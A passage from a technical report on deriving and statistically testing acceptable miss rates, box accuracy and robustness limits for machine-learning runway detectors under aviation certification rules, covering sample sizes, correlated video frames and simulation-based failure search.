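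That calculation is too strict if the aircraft's motion sensors can bridge the 0.6 seconds that one set lasts. Two limits would be better, one on failing to find the runway by a certain distance and another on losing it for longer than the system can bridge. Balduzzi and colleagues likewise analyse the probability of not detecting a runway separately from the mean time between interruptions. They also measure how long errors persist from frame to frame, which the binomial model does not capture.

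A higher frame rate makes the independence assumption more dangerous. If the camera took 24 images in the time it now takes to capture 12, and the software required 12 detections, the calculated risk (the binomial sum at $p=0.1$) would fall by a factor of nearly 600, from $5.0\times10^{-5}$ to $8.6\times10^{-8}$. But the haze in front of the aircraft would be the same, and most of the new images would be close copies of their neighbours that add very little evidence.

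False detections need their own calculation. Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing the detector could mistake for the sign, and treats each image as either a hit or a miss. But a camera image of an airport can contain the right runway, a parallel one and a taxiway, and the detector may box any of them. Counting detections won't rule out a taxiway that looks like a runway from every point on the approach, because the detector can box it six times as easily as it can the runway. Pai proposes a multinomial model for future work, which could give hits, misses and wrong boxes separate probabilities but would still need an allowance for clustering.

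Errors in the corners and in the computed position need a limit too. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis with Leonardo Helicopters on a runway alignment system, proposes the exceedance rate for continuous outputs of this kind. It is the share of outputs whose error is larger than a set tolerance:

$$\mathrm{ExR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(|\hat y_i-y_i|>\tau\big)$$

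Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted value, $y_i$ the true one and $\tau$ the tolerance. An error either exceeds the tolerance or doesn't, so an analyst can give errors that exceed it a share of the fault tree, as Pai does with misses. But position errors can also cluster. Averaging twelve errors makes the typical error about 3.5 times smaller if they are independent, but no smaller if they are identical.

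Finally, a runway function may be more severe than a taxi warning. If the allocation and the confirmation rule stay the same, the binomial sum gives these limits:

| Severity | Objective per encounter | Highest miss probability per image |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 12.4% |
| Major | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 6.1% |
| Hazardous | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 3.1% |

An objective 10,000 times stricter appears to require a detector only four times better, because seven independent misses have to coincide and halving $p$ therefore cuts the calculated risk by a factor of about 100. This benefit disappears when the misses share a cause. If glare or fog within the ODD hid the runway from the detector throughout three approaches in a million, the system would exceed the limit for a major condition however well it performed on all the other approaches. For a major condition, the binding requirement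 therefore applies to whole approaches in each difficult operating condition, and a per-image recall of 94% or 97% is at most a target for the developer.

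## Setting an acceptable level for each metric

Besides a per-image miss limit, an applicant needs levels of bias, variance, stability and robustness under EASA's Objective LM-02, and a landing function also needs one for the accuracy of the box. No published work seems to derive all of these levels from a safety objective. The table separates the published steps from worked illustrations, which use Pai's limit of 0.124 for a minor failure condition and apply his twelve-image rule to runways.

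| Level | Published step | Worked illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Subtract a margin for the generalisation gap (Dalla Corte) | Two standard deviations between retrainings |
| Stability | None | Count lost confirmations |
| Box and corners | Divide the tolerable system error by the sensitivity (Dalla Corte) | Pixel limits for the example runway |
| Robustness | Separate limits for difficult conditions (Dalla Corte) | Miss limits for three conditions |

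### Published runway requirements

Balduzzi and colleagues give the most detailed public requirements for a runway system. They tested Daedalean's landing system in Florida in March 2021, with FAA staff on board. These are sample requirements for the network that works out the runway's geometry from a crop of the camera image:

| Quantity | Required range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles (0.56 to 3.7 km) |
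| Height above ground | 100 to 2,300 feet (30 to 700 m) |
| Approach angle | 2.5° to 8° |
| Image brightness | 30 to 140 |
| Image contrast | 25 to 95 |
| Image sharpness | Above 4.5 |
| Processing time per image | Under 5 milliseconds |

The system also needs visibility of at least 4 kilometres and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. Apart from the processing time, all these numbers describe the images the network must handle, and none of them limits how often it may fail. Taken literally, the requirement that the network "shall identify runways" in these ranges means it must identify them every time.

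Balduzzi and colleagues list seven measures for the whole system that need target values, including false detections per flight hour, the probability of not detecting a visible runway for more than $t$ seconds, and the precision of the computed position. They do not specify $t$ or any of the targets.

Their hazard analysis is more useful for setting levels because it rates each failure for two uses of the same system:

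| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Landing with no pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection lost | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost without an alert | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance with an alert | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance without an alert | Major | Catastrophic |

In the advisory system, a missed runway is a minor failure, so a limit like Pai's is a reasonable starting point. False boxes need a stricter limit because the system's fault tree lists locking on to the wrong runway, or on to something that isn't a runway, as a cause of wrong guidance without an alert, which is a major failure. The risk is realistic, since the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges while the aircraft was cruising between airports.

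They also calculate how often a miss rate of 0.1 would interrupt the tracking of a runway. At six images a second, a tracker that drops the runway after five consecutive misses would lose it in about 1.6% of five-minute tracks. With a threshold of ten misses, the proportion would fall to about $1.6\times10^{-7}$. A developer could therefore meet a limit on interruptions by changing the tracker without changing the detector. But the calculation assumes that misses are independent, and a tracker with a higher threshold has to estimate the runway's position for longer without a detection.

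### Variance and bias

Suppose a developer retrains the detector several times and the miss rates average 0.10. Keeping two standard deviations between that average and the limit of 0.124 gives a maximum spread of

$$\sigma\le\frac{0.124-0.10}{2}=0.012$$

If the miss rates follow a normal distribution, about one retrained detector in 44 would still exceed the limit.

It is better to limit the average miss rate plus two standard deviations to 0.124 than to limit the standard deviation alone to 0.012, because the combined limit lets a more accurate training process vary more. A process with an average miss rate of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.02 would fail the 0.012 limit, although almost all its detectors would have miss rates below 0.10.

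The limit applies to the spread of true miss rates, which is smaller than the measured spread. If several detectors all have a true miss rate of 0.10 but miss unrelated images, their measured rates on 1,000 images will differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.0095, which is most of the permitted 0.012.

This level only helps to predict whether the next retrained detector will pass, since the detector on the aircraft must itself meet the miss limit. Dalla Corte uses a margin for a different purpose, subtracting an upper bound on the generalisation gap, $\varepsilon$, from the permitted failure rate. A model allowed to fail on 10% of inputs in service must then fail on no more than $10\%-\varepsilon$ in the test. An applicant who plans to retrain needs both margins.

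Balduzzi and colleagues monitored the disagreement between four networks that differed only in their starting weights, but set no limit on it. The networks disagreed more than expected for such similar models, which the researchers say might be a sign of instability.

They also show why a bias level has to apply to each runway separately. They left one runway out of their performance guarantees because its errors were clearly biased and would have shifted the computed glide slope up or down. They suspect that the network had too little training data for that runway. An average over all runways would have diluted this runway's bias.

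### Stability

A stability limit on every movement of the box would penalise detectors for changes that don't affect the landing. Missed detections matter only if they stop the system from confirming the runway. The developer can replay recorded encounters with the expected noise and blur added to all twelve images, and count an encounter as unstable only if the system confirmed the runway in the original images but not in the altered ones. Because confirmation requires six detections, an encounter with twelve has to lose seven to count as unstable, while an encounter with six has to lose only one.

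With independent misses at a rate of 0.10, the twelve-image rule fails in $5\times10^{-5}$ of encounters, against an objective of $2\times10^{-4}$, so added noise and blur may cost the confirmation in at most 1.5 encounters in 10,000. Few developers will have enough recordings to measure that, and a limit on single images is easier to test. If the perturbation hides a share $r$ of the runways that the detector would otherwise find, the miss probability rises to

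$$0.10+0.90\,r$$

This reaches 0.124 when $r$ is about 2.7%.

However, the variance level already uses the same margin of 0.024, so an applicant who sets the variance and stability levels separately could meet both and still exceed the miss limit. If a third of the margin goes to stability, the detector may lose only 0.9% of the runways it had found, and the permitted spread between retrainings falls from 0.012 to 0.008.

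Test images from real flights already contain ordinary noise and blur, so the measured miss rate includes their effect. The applicant needs a stability allowance only for disturbances missing from the recordings, such as those caused by an older sensor or stronger vibration. A perturbation that makes the system confirm a taxiway counts towards the stricter limit on false boxes.

### Box and corner accuracy

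To set a limit on box accuracy, the developer has to start from the position error that the guidance can tolerate. Dalla Corte takes the tolerance from regulations where they exist, such as the international manual on performance-based navigation. Failing that, it comes from an equivalent conventional system, and as a last resort from engineering judgement agreed with the regulator. One way to support that judgement is to divide the largest error the system can accept by the sensitivity:

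$$L\le\frac{\Delta_{\max}}{k}$$

Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest acceptable error in the final quantity, $k$ is the factor by which the later calculation multiplies the model's error, and $L$ is the tolerance on the model's output.

For the example runway and camera, suppose the guidance can tolerate an error of 5% in distance and 0.3 degrees in the vertical and sideways angles. The 0.3 degrees is the width of the corridor that Balduzzi and colleagues used to compare their guidance with GPS, not a requirement. Taking each quantity separately on a three-degree approach, these are the largest acceptable errors in pixels:

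| Distance | Runway width | Runway height in the image | Sideways shift of the whole runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 0.75 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 km | 1.5 | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| 1 km | 4.5 | 7.9 | 10.5 |

The width has the tightest limit at every distance. A limit of 4.5 pixels is adequate at 1 kilometre, but at 6 kilometres it would permit a distance error of about 30%. Sub-pixel accuracy is plausible. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network on LARD images to predict the runway's corners and estimate its own errors, and the estimates were below one pixel. The researchers also warn that the position calculation becomes sensitive to small corner errors at low altitude. The developer therefore has to calculate $k$ for the shallowest approach in the ODD as well as for the usual one.

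The applicant must also state how often an error may exceed the tolerance. Filtering reduces errors that change quickly from image to image, but Balduzzi and colleagues found that their geometry network's errors stayed correlated for about 3 seconds on average, or 18 images. Averaging 12 images (2 seconds) would therefore remove little of the error. A persistent error beyond the tolerance gives wrong guidance, which is a major failure if nothing alerts the pilot.

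These limits apply to the corners. The box can be less accurate, as long as the crop contains the whole runway at a high enough resolution. Daedalean's system enlarges each box to three times its size before cropping. If that means three times the width and height, a predicted box of the right size can be a whole runway width to one side, with an IoU of zero, and the crop will still contain the runway.

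Resolution sets the upper limit on the size of the box. At 1 kilometre, an exact box 90 pixels wide produces a crop 270 pixels wide, which the software shrinks to 128 pixels, so each pixel of the crop covers 2.1 pixels of the original image. If the predicted box is twice as wide and twice as tall as the exact box, each pixel covers 4.2, and the geometry network has to measure the runway's width to about one pixel of the crop to stay within the tolerance of 4.5 original pixels. A box with an IoU of only 0.25 might therefore be good enough for this design, while even 0.96 can be too low for a design that crops exactly to the box. An IoU limit taken from a system with a different crop therefore has no clear meaning.

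### A limit for each condition

As in the low-sun example, an average miss rate can meet its limit while the system fails far too often. Suppose an aircraft meets nominal, degraded and severe conditions in 90%, 8% and 2% of encounters. The table applies the twelve-image rule to each, treating misses as independent within a condition:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate per image | Chance of not confirming the runway | Contribution to all encounters |
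|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 90% | 0.05 | 0.00005% | 0.00005% |
| Degraded | 8% | 0.4 | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Severe | 2% | 0.9 | 99.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 100% | 0.095 | | 3.3% |

The average miss rate of 0.095 meets a limit of 0.1, but the system fails to confirm the runway in about 3.3% of encounters, over 160 times the objective of $2\times10^{-4}$. Nearly all the failures come from a tenth of the encounters. Improving the detector in nominal conditions would lower the average miss rate without preventing these failures.

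A correct limit has to work with the chance of failure in each condition. If $w_c$ is the share of encounters in condition $c$, $q_c$ is the chance of failure there and $Q$ is the objective, then

$$\sum_c w_c\,q_c\le Q$$

The simplest way to satisfy this is to require $q_c\le Q$ in every condition, which means a miss rate of at most 0.124. The total then meets the objective whatever the mix of conditions. The applicant could also allocate more of the objective to the difficult conditions. If nominal conditions get 10% of it and the other two get 45% each, the limit on the miss rate becomes 0.088 in nominal conditions and 0.163 and 0.205 in the other two. The detector in the example has miss rates of 0.4 and 0.9 in the difficult conditions, so it would fail by a wide margin under either scheme.

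Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, divide a safety target among operating contexts in a similar way. Their example is an aircraft that taxis itself, with a target of at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. For one context, a wet runway at dusk in low visibility, they set a limit of one departure in 100,000 operations if 10% of all operations take place in it. That limit uses up the whole target, because 10% of $10^{-5}$ is $10^{-6}$, so it is acceptable only if departures in all other contexts are negligible. If ten contexts, each with 10% of operations, had the same limit, the total could reach ten times the target.

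Dalla Corte proposes actual numbers for individual conditions. They apply to the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is larger than the tolerance:

| Severity | Limit over the whole test set | Limit in each critical condition |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% − ε | 15% |
| Major | 5% − ε | 7.5% |

The developer divides the ODD into bins, for example by light and visibility, before choosing a model. A bin is critical if its exceedance rate is among the worst fifth or if it has very little data. After choosing the model, the developer freezes the bins and checks the critical ones on the test set. If a bin fails, the developer must exclude it from the ODD or return to training.

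This procedure would catch the detector in the example. The percentages have a weaker basis, since the thesis defends them as ambitious but achievable with current technology and does not derive them from a safety objective. They are close to the twelve-image rule's limits of 12.4% for minor conditions and 6.1% for major ones, but this looks accidental because the thesis doesn't assume such a confirmation step.

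Dalla Corte's thesis justifies looser limits for critical conditions on the grounds that aircraft spend little time in them. This justification holds only if that time is short enough. With a miss rate of 15%, the twelve-image rule fails in $6.7\times10^{-4}$ of encounters, so such conditions could make up at most 30% of encounters even if the system never failed elsewhere. The thesis sets no levels for stability or robustness, leaving them to learning assurance.

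An unfamiliar airport can be a critical condition too. Partway through training, Balduzzi and colleagues measured how accurately their network located the near end of the runway. The median error was 1.6 pixels on images similar to the training data and 17.3 pixels on runways absent from it. The 95th percentile rose from 18 to 312 pixels. A system approved for any paved runway would need a separate limit for runways absent from its training data.

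### Shrinking the operational design domain

If the detector can't meet the limit in some condition, the applicant can remove that condition from the ODD. In the example, if the applicant removes only the severe conditions, the system still fails in 1.3% of the remaining encounters, 65 times the objective. Removing the degraded conditions as well reduces the failure rate to about $5\times10^{-7}$, well within the objective, but leaves the crew without guidance in a tenth of encounters. This may be acceptable for an advisory system, provided the crew knows when guidance is unavailable.

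Researchers often start with a narrow operational design domain. Dario and colleagues assume clear daylight, no fog, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and only one runway on which the aircraft is properly placed to land. Such results can support approval for those conditions but can't be used to set a limit for dusk or haze.

Experts usually draw the boundary by setting a range for each parameter, which works badly when the problem is a combination, such as low sun on a wet runway. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the boundary from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition $i$ inside the ODD gets a bell-shaped function $a_i$ that equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. A new condition $x$ then has the score

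$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\big(1-a_i(x)\big)$$

and lies inside the ODD if its score reaches a set threshold. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method narrows the function that contributes most to the score, and repeats this until the score is low enough.

A developer could use this method to exclude conditions in which the detector exceeds its miss limit, although Christensen and colleagues don't propose that. The new boundary could fit the failures in one test set but leave similar conditions inside the ODD, so the developer would have to test the detector on new images from the smaller ODD. The boundary also has to use quantities available to the crew or the aircraft before they rely on the guidance, such as reported visibility and the height of the sun.

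Crews also have to respect the boundary. Denney and Pai use the term "practical drift" to describe how operators can gradually relax safety measures because nothing has gone wrong so far. A crew that has used the guidance in light haze ten times without trouble may start to treat haze as permitted. With an average miss rate of 0.4, the twelve-image rule would still confirm the runway in about 84% of such encounters, so a short run of successes is very weak evidence that the exclusion was unnecessary.

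### Other grounds for a limit

A safety objective is the best basis for a maximum failure rate because it is based on the consequences for the aircraft. Applicants and regulators can also compare the detector with pilots or existing equipment, require every reasonable improvement, or follow the standards for road vehicles. These approaches work better in addition to a safety objective than in place of one.

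**Parity with pilots.** Pilots already find the runway by eye on a visual approach, so it seems reasonable to require a detector to do at least as well. The comparison is easy to understand and can reveal weaknesses that an error rate does not show. During the evening flight in Florida, the FAA pilots could see the runway when Balduzzi and colleagues' system could not detect it. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the pilots' view. Some of these approaches were outside the system's stated conditions, but the comparison still identified a practical limit of the equipment.

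Expressing parity with pilots as a number requires measuring how often pilots miss runways in each condition. Even equal miss rates wouldn't mean equal safety, because a detector might mistake a river with two bridges for a runway, which a pilot is unlikely to do. Parity is the wrong test for an advisory system, because a detector that misses exactly the runways the pilot misses adds no protection. A detector with a higher miss rate can still be valuable if it finds runways the pilot overlooks.

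One way to set acceptable levels is to require a vision system to match the instrument landing system, which has established limits on accuracy and integrity. For the categories used in the lowest visibility, international standards limit the probability that a transmitter radiates false guidance to $0.5\times10^{-9}$ per landing. The accuracy limits are a sensible basis for the position tolerance, as Dalla Corte's second option suggests. The integrity limit is much harder to transfer, because it applies to monitored transmitters whose failures engineers can analyse component by component. Requiring it everywhere would also rule out cameras at small airfields that have no instrument landing system, where the alternative is an unaided pilot.

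The "as low as reasonably practicable" principle in British safety law requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is useful when a detector meets its limit but has a known defect. If it always misses one particular runway, and 200 more training images would correct that, the developer should add them whatever the average miss rate is. But LM-02 requires a number to be written down before training, and the principle doesn't provide one. Used alone, it could also excuse a poor detector because improving it would be expensive. British regulators avoid this by also setting an upper limit on risk, and cost cannot normally justify exceeding it. A safety objective can serve as that limit.

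**ISO 21448.** This 2022 standard for road vehicles concerns hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for example because a camera system doesn't recognise a pedestrian in low sun. A missed runway is the same kind of failure. The standard separates an acceptance criterion, which expresses what level of risk is reasonable, from a validation target, which is the value that testing must reach to show that the criterion is met. One of its example calculations works back from a tolerable rate of harm $A$ to a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour $R$:

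$$R=\frac{A}{P_E\,P_C\,P_S}$$

$P_E$ is the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where the behaviour can cause harm, $P_C$ the probability that nobody prevents the accident, and $P_S$ the probability that the accident is severe enough to count.

Suppose society tolerates one serious accident from misleading landing guidance in $10^8$ approaches. If misleading guidance is dangerous in one case in ten, the pilot fails to correct it in one case in 100, and half of the resulting accidents are serious, the system may give misleading guidance in at most $2\times10^{-5}$ of approaches. If the pilot fails to correct it in one case in ten, the limit falls to $2\times10^{-6}$.

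Aviation's severity classes also contain an assumption about the pilot, though it is less obvious than in this calculation. Balduzzi and colleagues' ratings for unannounced wrong guidance correspond to objectives of $10^{-5}$ per flight hour with a pilot and $10^{-9}$ without one. The classification therefore in effect assumes that the pilot prevents all but one in 10,000 of the accidents. An applicant should have evidence for that, especially if pilots grow used to guidance that is nearly always right.

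ISO 21448 mentions several principles for choosing a tolerable rate of harm, including parity with existing systems and reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, but it doesn't set the rate. The applicant therefore still has to make some of the same choices. The standard's distinction between known and unknown hazardous scenarios is still useful for runways, because limits for each listed condition don't cover conditions nobody thought to list.

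**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, extends the road-vehicle standards to AI. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, manage the data through its whole life, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This supports the order of Pai's derivation, which works from the consequences down to the model. But ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general pass mark for recall or robustness, and complying with it doesn't count as complying with aviation rules.

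Copying a limit from a benchmark is the easiest option, and it shows that somebody has reached the score. A developer whose detector does much worse than published models on the same images should explain why. But the score depends on the current models and the benchmark's mix of images, neither of which is related to how much error is safe during a landing.

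## How much testing a threshold needs

A detector can meet its limit in a short test by luck. The applicant has to test it on enough images to make luck an unlikely explanation. That takes between a few dozen and billions of images, depending on the limit, and far more when the images resemble one another, as successive video frames do.

### Tests with no failures

In the simplest test, a detector passes only if it makes no mistakes. If it misses the runway with probability $p$ in each image and the images are independent, it finds the runway in all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester chooses $n$ so that a detector exactly at the limit would pass with a probability of at most $\alpha$:

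$$(1-p)^n\le\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, which statisticians call 95% confidence, a miss limit of 0.1 requires 29 images. For small $p$ the formula gives about $3/p$:

| Limit | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Miss probability of 0.1 per image | 29 images |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ missed signs per encounter (Pai's objective) | about 15,000 encounters |
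| $10^{-5}$ per flight hour (major) | about 300,000 hours |
| $10^{-9}$ per flight hour (catastrophic) | about 3 billion hours |

Five hundred airliners, each flying eight hours a day, would log 300,000 hours in 75 days and three billion hours in about 2,000 years.

A test this strict also rejects many good detectors. One with a true miss rate of 5%, half the limit, has only a 23% chance of finding the runway in 29 images out of 29. Allowing some misses makes the test fairer but longer. All three of these tests give 95% confidence that the miss probability is below 0.1:

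| Misses allowed | Images needed | Chance that a detector with a 5% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |
| 10 | 167 | 78% |

Tests of whole encounters have the same problem. Even if Pai's sign detector missed only one sign in 20,000, as the binomial sum predicts, it would have a 47% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a failure. If the developer then retrains it, the count restarts from zero, because the new detector may fail on signs that the old one found.

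### The limits of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, sets out the classic argument against proving very low failure rates by testing. A system that fails with a probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. Seeing one failure would take over a million years on average with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A good estimate would take even longer because it requires more than one failure.

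Using a record of past repairs may not shorten the test enough to make it practical. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over a series of bug fixes. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. This method suits neural networks even less well, because a software repair usually leaves most of a program unchanged, whereas retraining can alter the output for every image.

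Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice. Each kind supports a limited claim, and all of them combined often fall several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Society can then accept the system with limited confidence, decline to use it, or openly set a less demanding requirement.

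In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that a good process is evidence that a program may have no faults, not that it fails at a particular rate. They are answering engineers who think nobody should ask for failure probabilities because they make no sense for design faults, and others who accept the arithmetic and conclude that aviation was right to rely on a rigorous process instead. The developers of a runway detector can't argue that it is probably free of faults, so they have to measure how often it fails.

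Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, although other researchers often credit them with one of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ failures per demand. How low a failure rate testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget. The 1993 argument rules out testing as the only evidence for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. It is a much weaker argument against relying on testing alone for advisory detectors, whose reliability objectives are far less strict.

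Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but run quickly in tests. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over ten hours of operation takes little more than a year.

Simulation could bring a landing system closer to that case. Three billion simulated approaches of 1,570 images each come to about $4.7\times10^{12}$ images. A thousand processors, each rendering and checking 1,000 images a second, would finish in about eight weeks. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests possible, but point out that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the program that decides whether each answer is right. For a camera system, much of that doubt concerns whether the simulated images look like real ones.

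### Measuring a miss rate close to its limit

Twenty-nine hits in a row are enough for a detector that hardly ever misses. A detector whose true miss rate is just under the limit needs a much longer test, because the tester has to measure the rate accurately. Pai calculates the test length for the sign detector, whose true miss rate may be at most 0.124 and whose measured miss rate may be at most 0.1. The calculation allows the measured rate to differ from the true rate by half the difference between these limits, or 0.012.

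Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a larger difference. For a true miss probability $p$, a measured rate $\hat p$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and $n$ independent images,

$$P\big(|\hat p-p|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To keep this probability to at most $\delta$, the tester needs

$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.012$ and $\delta=10^{-3}$, this is $7.601/0.000288$, or 26,393 images after rounding up. If the detector misses 10% of them, its true miss probability is at most 11.2%, unless the sample is misleading, which has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

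The required sample size depends far more on the tolerance than on the confidence. Using the whole margin of 0.024 would reduce it to 6,599, while relaxing $\delta$ to 5% would only reduce it to 12,809. Pai chose $\delta = 10^{-3}$ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the two need not match, because $\delta$ limits the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion from the test, while the objective limits how often the system fails.

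Pai calls the sample size a pessimistic bound. The inequality has to hold even for a miss rate of 50%, where chance variation is greatest. The normal approximation, which Pai suggests as an alternative, gives a sample size of about 6,800 images for a miss rate near 10%.

### Frames from the same approach

All these figures are for independent images, and successive frames are not independent. Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it does require them to be independent.

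Suppose each approach supplies $m$ frames and the correlation between hits and misses in any two of them is $\rho$. The measured miss rate then varies as much as it would with a smaller number of independent images, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 frames per approach and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 50.5, so 26,393 frames count as only about 520 independent ones. Putting 520 into Hoeffding's formula widens the tolerance from 0.012 to about 0.085. A measured miss rate of 10% would then establish only that the true rate is below about 18.5%, which is far above Pai's limit.

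Extra frames from the same approach soon stop helping. These are the numbers of approaches needed for an effective sample of 26,393 when the correlation is 0.5:

| Frames per approach | Approaches | Frames in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,393 | 26,393 |
| 2 | 19,795 | 39,590 |
| 10 | 14,516 | 145,160 |
| 100 | 13,328 | 1,332,800 |

One approach counts as at most $1/\rho$ independent images (two here), however many frames the camera takes. Money is therefore better spent on more approaches than on a higher frame rate or more labels per approach.

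The effective sample size is an approximation, and substituting it for $n$ in Hoeffding's inequality isn't strictly valid. A rigorous version treats the share of misses in each approach as one result between 0 and 1. It needs 26,393 independent approaches, however many frames each one supplies. Approaches can also resemble each other. If one aircraft makes ten approaches to the same runway on a hazy afternoon, for example, together they may be closer to one independent trial than to ten.

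### Bounds under LM-04 and LM-14

EASA asks for a calculation of this kind in LM-04, which requires applicants to provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation. Under such a bound, the generalisation gap $G$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$ with probability above $1-\delta$. Under LM-14, the applicant then checks the bound on the test data.

Pai suggests that the Hoeffding calculation could set the size of the training set as well as the test set. But the inequality holds only for a model that was fixed before anyone drew the images. Training adjusts the model to fit the training images, so its error on them is usually lower than its error on new images.

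Statistical learning theory deals with this by covering every model that training could have produced. One measure of how many different models a family offers is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. For a VC dimension $d$ and $n$ training examples, EASA gives the bound

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

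The VC dimension of YOLOv5-nano is probably higher than its number of weights, which is roughly two million. Even at two million, guaranteeing a gap below 0.012 would require about 170 billion training images. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would still require about 1.5 billion, over 100,000 times as many as LARD provides. The bound has to hold for the worst model in the family and the worst distribution of images, so it can greatly overstate the gap for the detector that training produces.

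EASA likewise considers these bounds "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data" for large models. It leaves room for sharper bounds in future and mentions compressing the model to reduce its complexity. For now, it points applicants to bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the size of the network but require a large test set.

A test-set bound remains practical when the developer compares several finished models on the same images. For $M$ models, the $2/\delta$ in Hoeffding's formula becomes $2M/\delta$. Comparing ten models then takes 34,388 images, up from 26,393 for one, and comparing a thousand takes 50,378. The bound holds only if the developer trains all the models without using the test images.

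LM-14 can become circular when used this way. If the applicant derives the bound from the test set, checking it on the same set adds nothing. The applicant could avoid this by deriving the bound from one set of held-back images and checking it on another.

To keep test data independent, EASA requires that the test set have no data point in common with the training and validation sets. But two video frames taken a twentieth of a second apart are different data points, so the rule, read literally, would let one into the training set and the other into the test set. Keeping all frames from an approach in the same set prevents this.

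Under LM-16, the performance evaluation must also cover all pairs of ODD parameters. If a rare pair, such as low sun and a wet runway, occurs in one image in 400, a randomly collected test set would need about 11,600 images to include 29 such cases.

### Resampling the test set

The miss rate is a simple average of hits and misses, so its uncertainty has a convenient formula, but many other metrics have none. For these, the bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty from the test set. The tester recalculates the metric on thousands of resampled test sets, and the spread of the results shows how much the metric could have varied by chance.

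Valot and colleagues used this method on their helicopter weight estimator. They required an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. They also required 99% confidence that the average error over the whole ODD lay within 5% of the test value, which raised the limit to 3.15%. The measured error was 1.9%, and 10,000 resamples put the upper bound of the confidence interval below 2%, so the model passed easily.

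A second method for checking the size of the test set, based on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, required more than 1,811 samples, and the test set had 2,110. The published standard deviation of 0.05 gives 1,811 only if the average error is about 0.06. With an average of 0.019 on the same scale, the formula would require about 18,400 samples. The standard deviation and the 0.019 average probably use different scales, one relative to the maximum weight and the other to the range between the empty and maximum weights. The narrow bootstrap interval supports this explanation.

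Bootstrapping works badly for rare failures. If a detector finds the runway in all 2,000 test images, every resample also contains 2,000 hits, so the bootstrapped miss rate is always exactly zero. The zero-failure formula correctly allows for a rate of up to 0.15%. Bootstrapping single video frames would also make the result look too certain, so the developer should resample whole approaches or flights. Each helicopter sample covers 12.5 seconds of flight data, and the model runs only at take-off, so these samples are probably closer to independent than the frames of a landing video.

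### Searching a simulator for failures

Random testing mostly uses easy images. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) instead search for failures, then correct their estimate of the failure probability for the bias this introduces. They tested a neural network that finds runways for Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. They used images from the X-Plane simulator and counted a missed runway as a failure.

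They varied the glide angle and the distance to the runway. The assumed glide angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The distances range from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and shorter distances are more likely because detection matters more as the aircraft gets closer.

From the results so far, the method builds a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts whether the detector will fail at any combination of angle and distance. In each round, it chooses three new combinations to simulate:

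- one where the surrogate is very uncertain, so that the search doesn't overlook whole regions;
- one near the predicted boundary between hits and misses, to locate the boundary more precisely;
- one from the region where the surrogate predicts failures, with likelier approaches drawn more often.

The first two rules also favour likely approaches at the start, but this preference fades over time. After the last round, the surrogate predicts a hit or a miss at each point $x_i$ on a grid of 500 angles by 500 distances. If $\hat g(x_i)$ is 1 for a predicted miss and 0 for a hit, and $w(x_i)$ is the likelihood of that combination in operation, the estimated failure probability is

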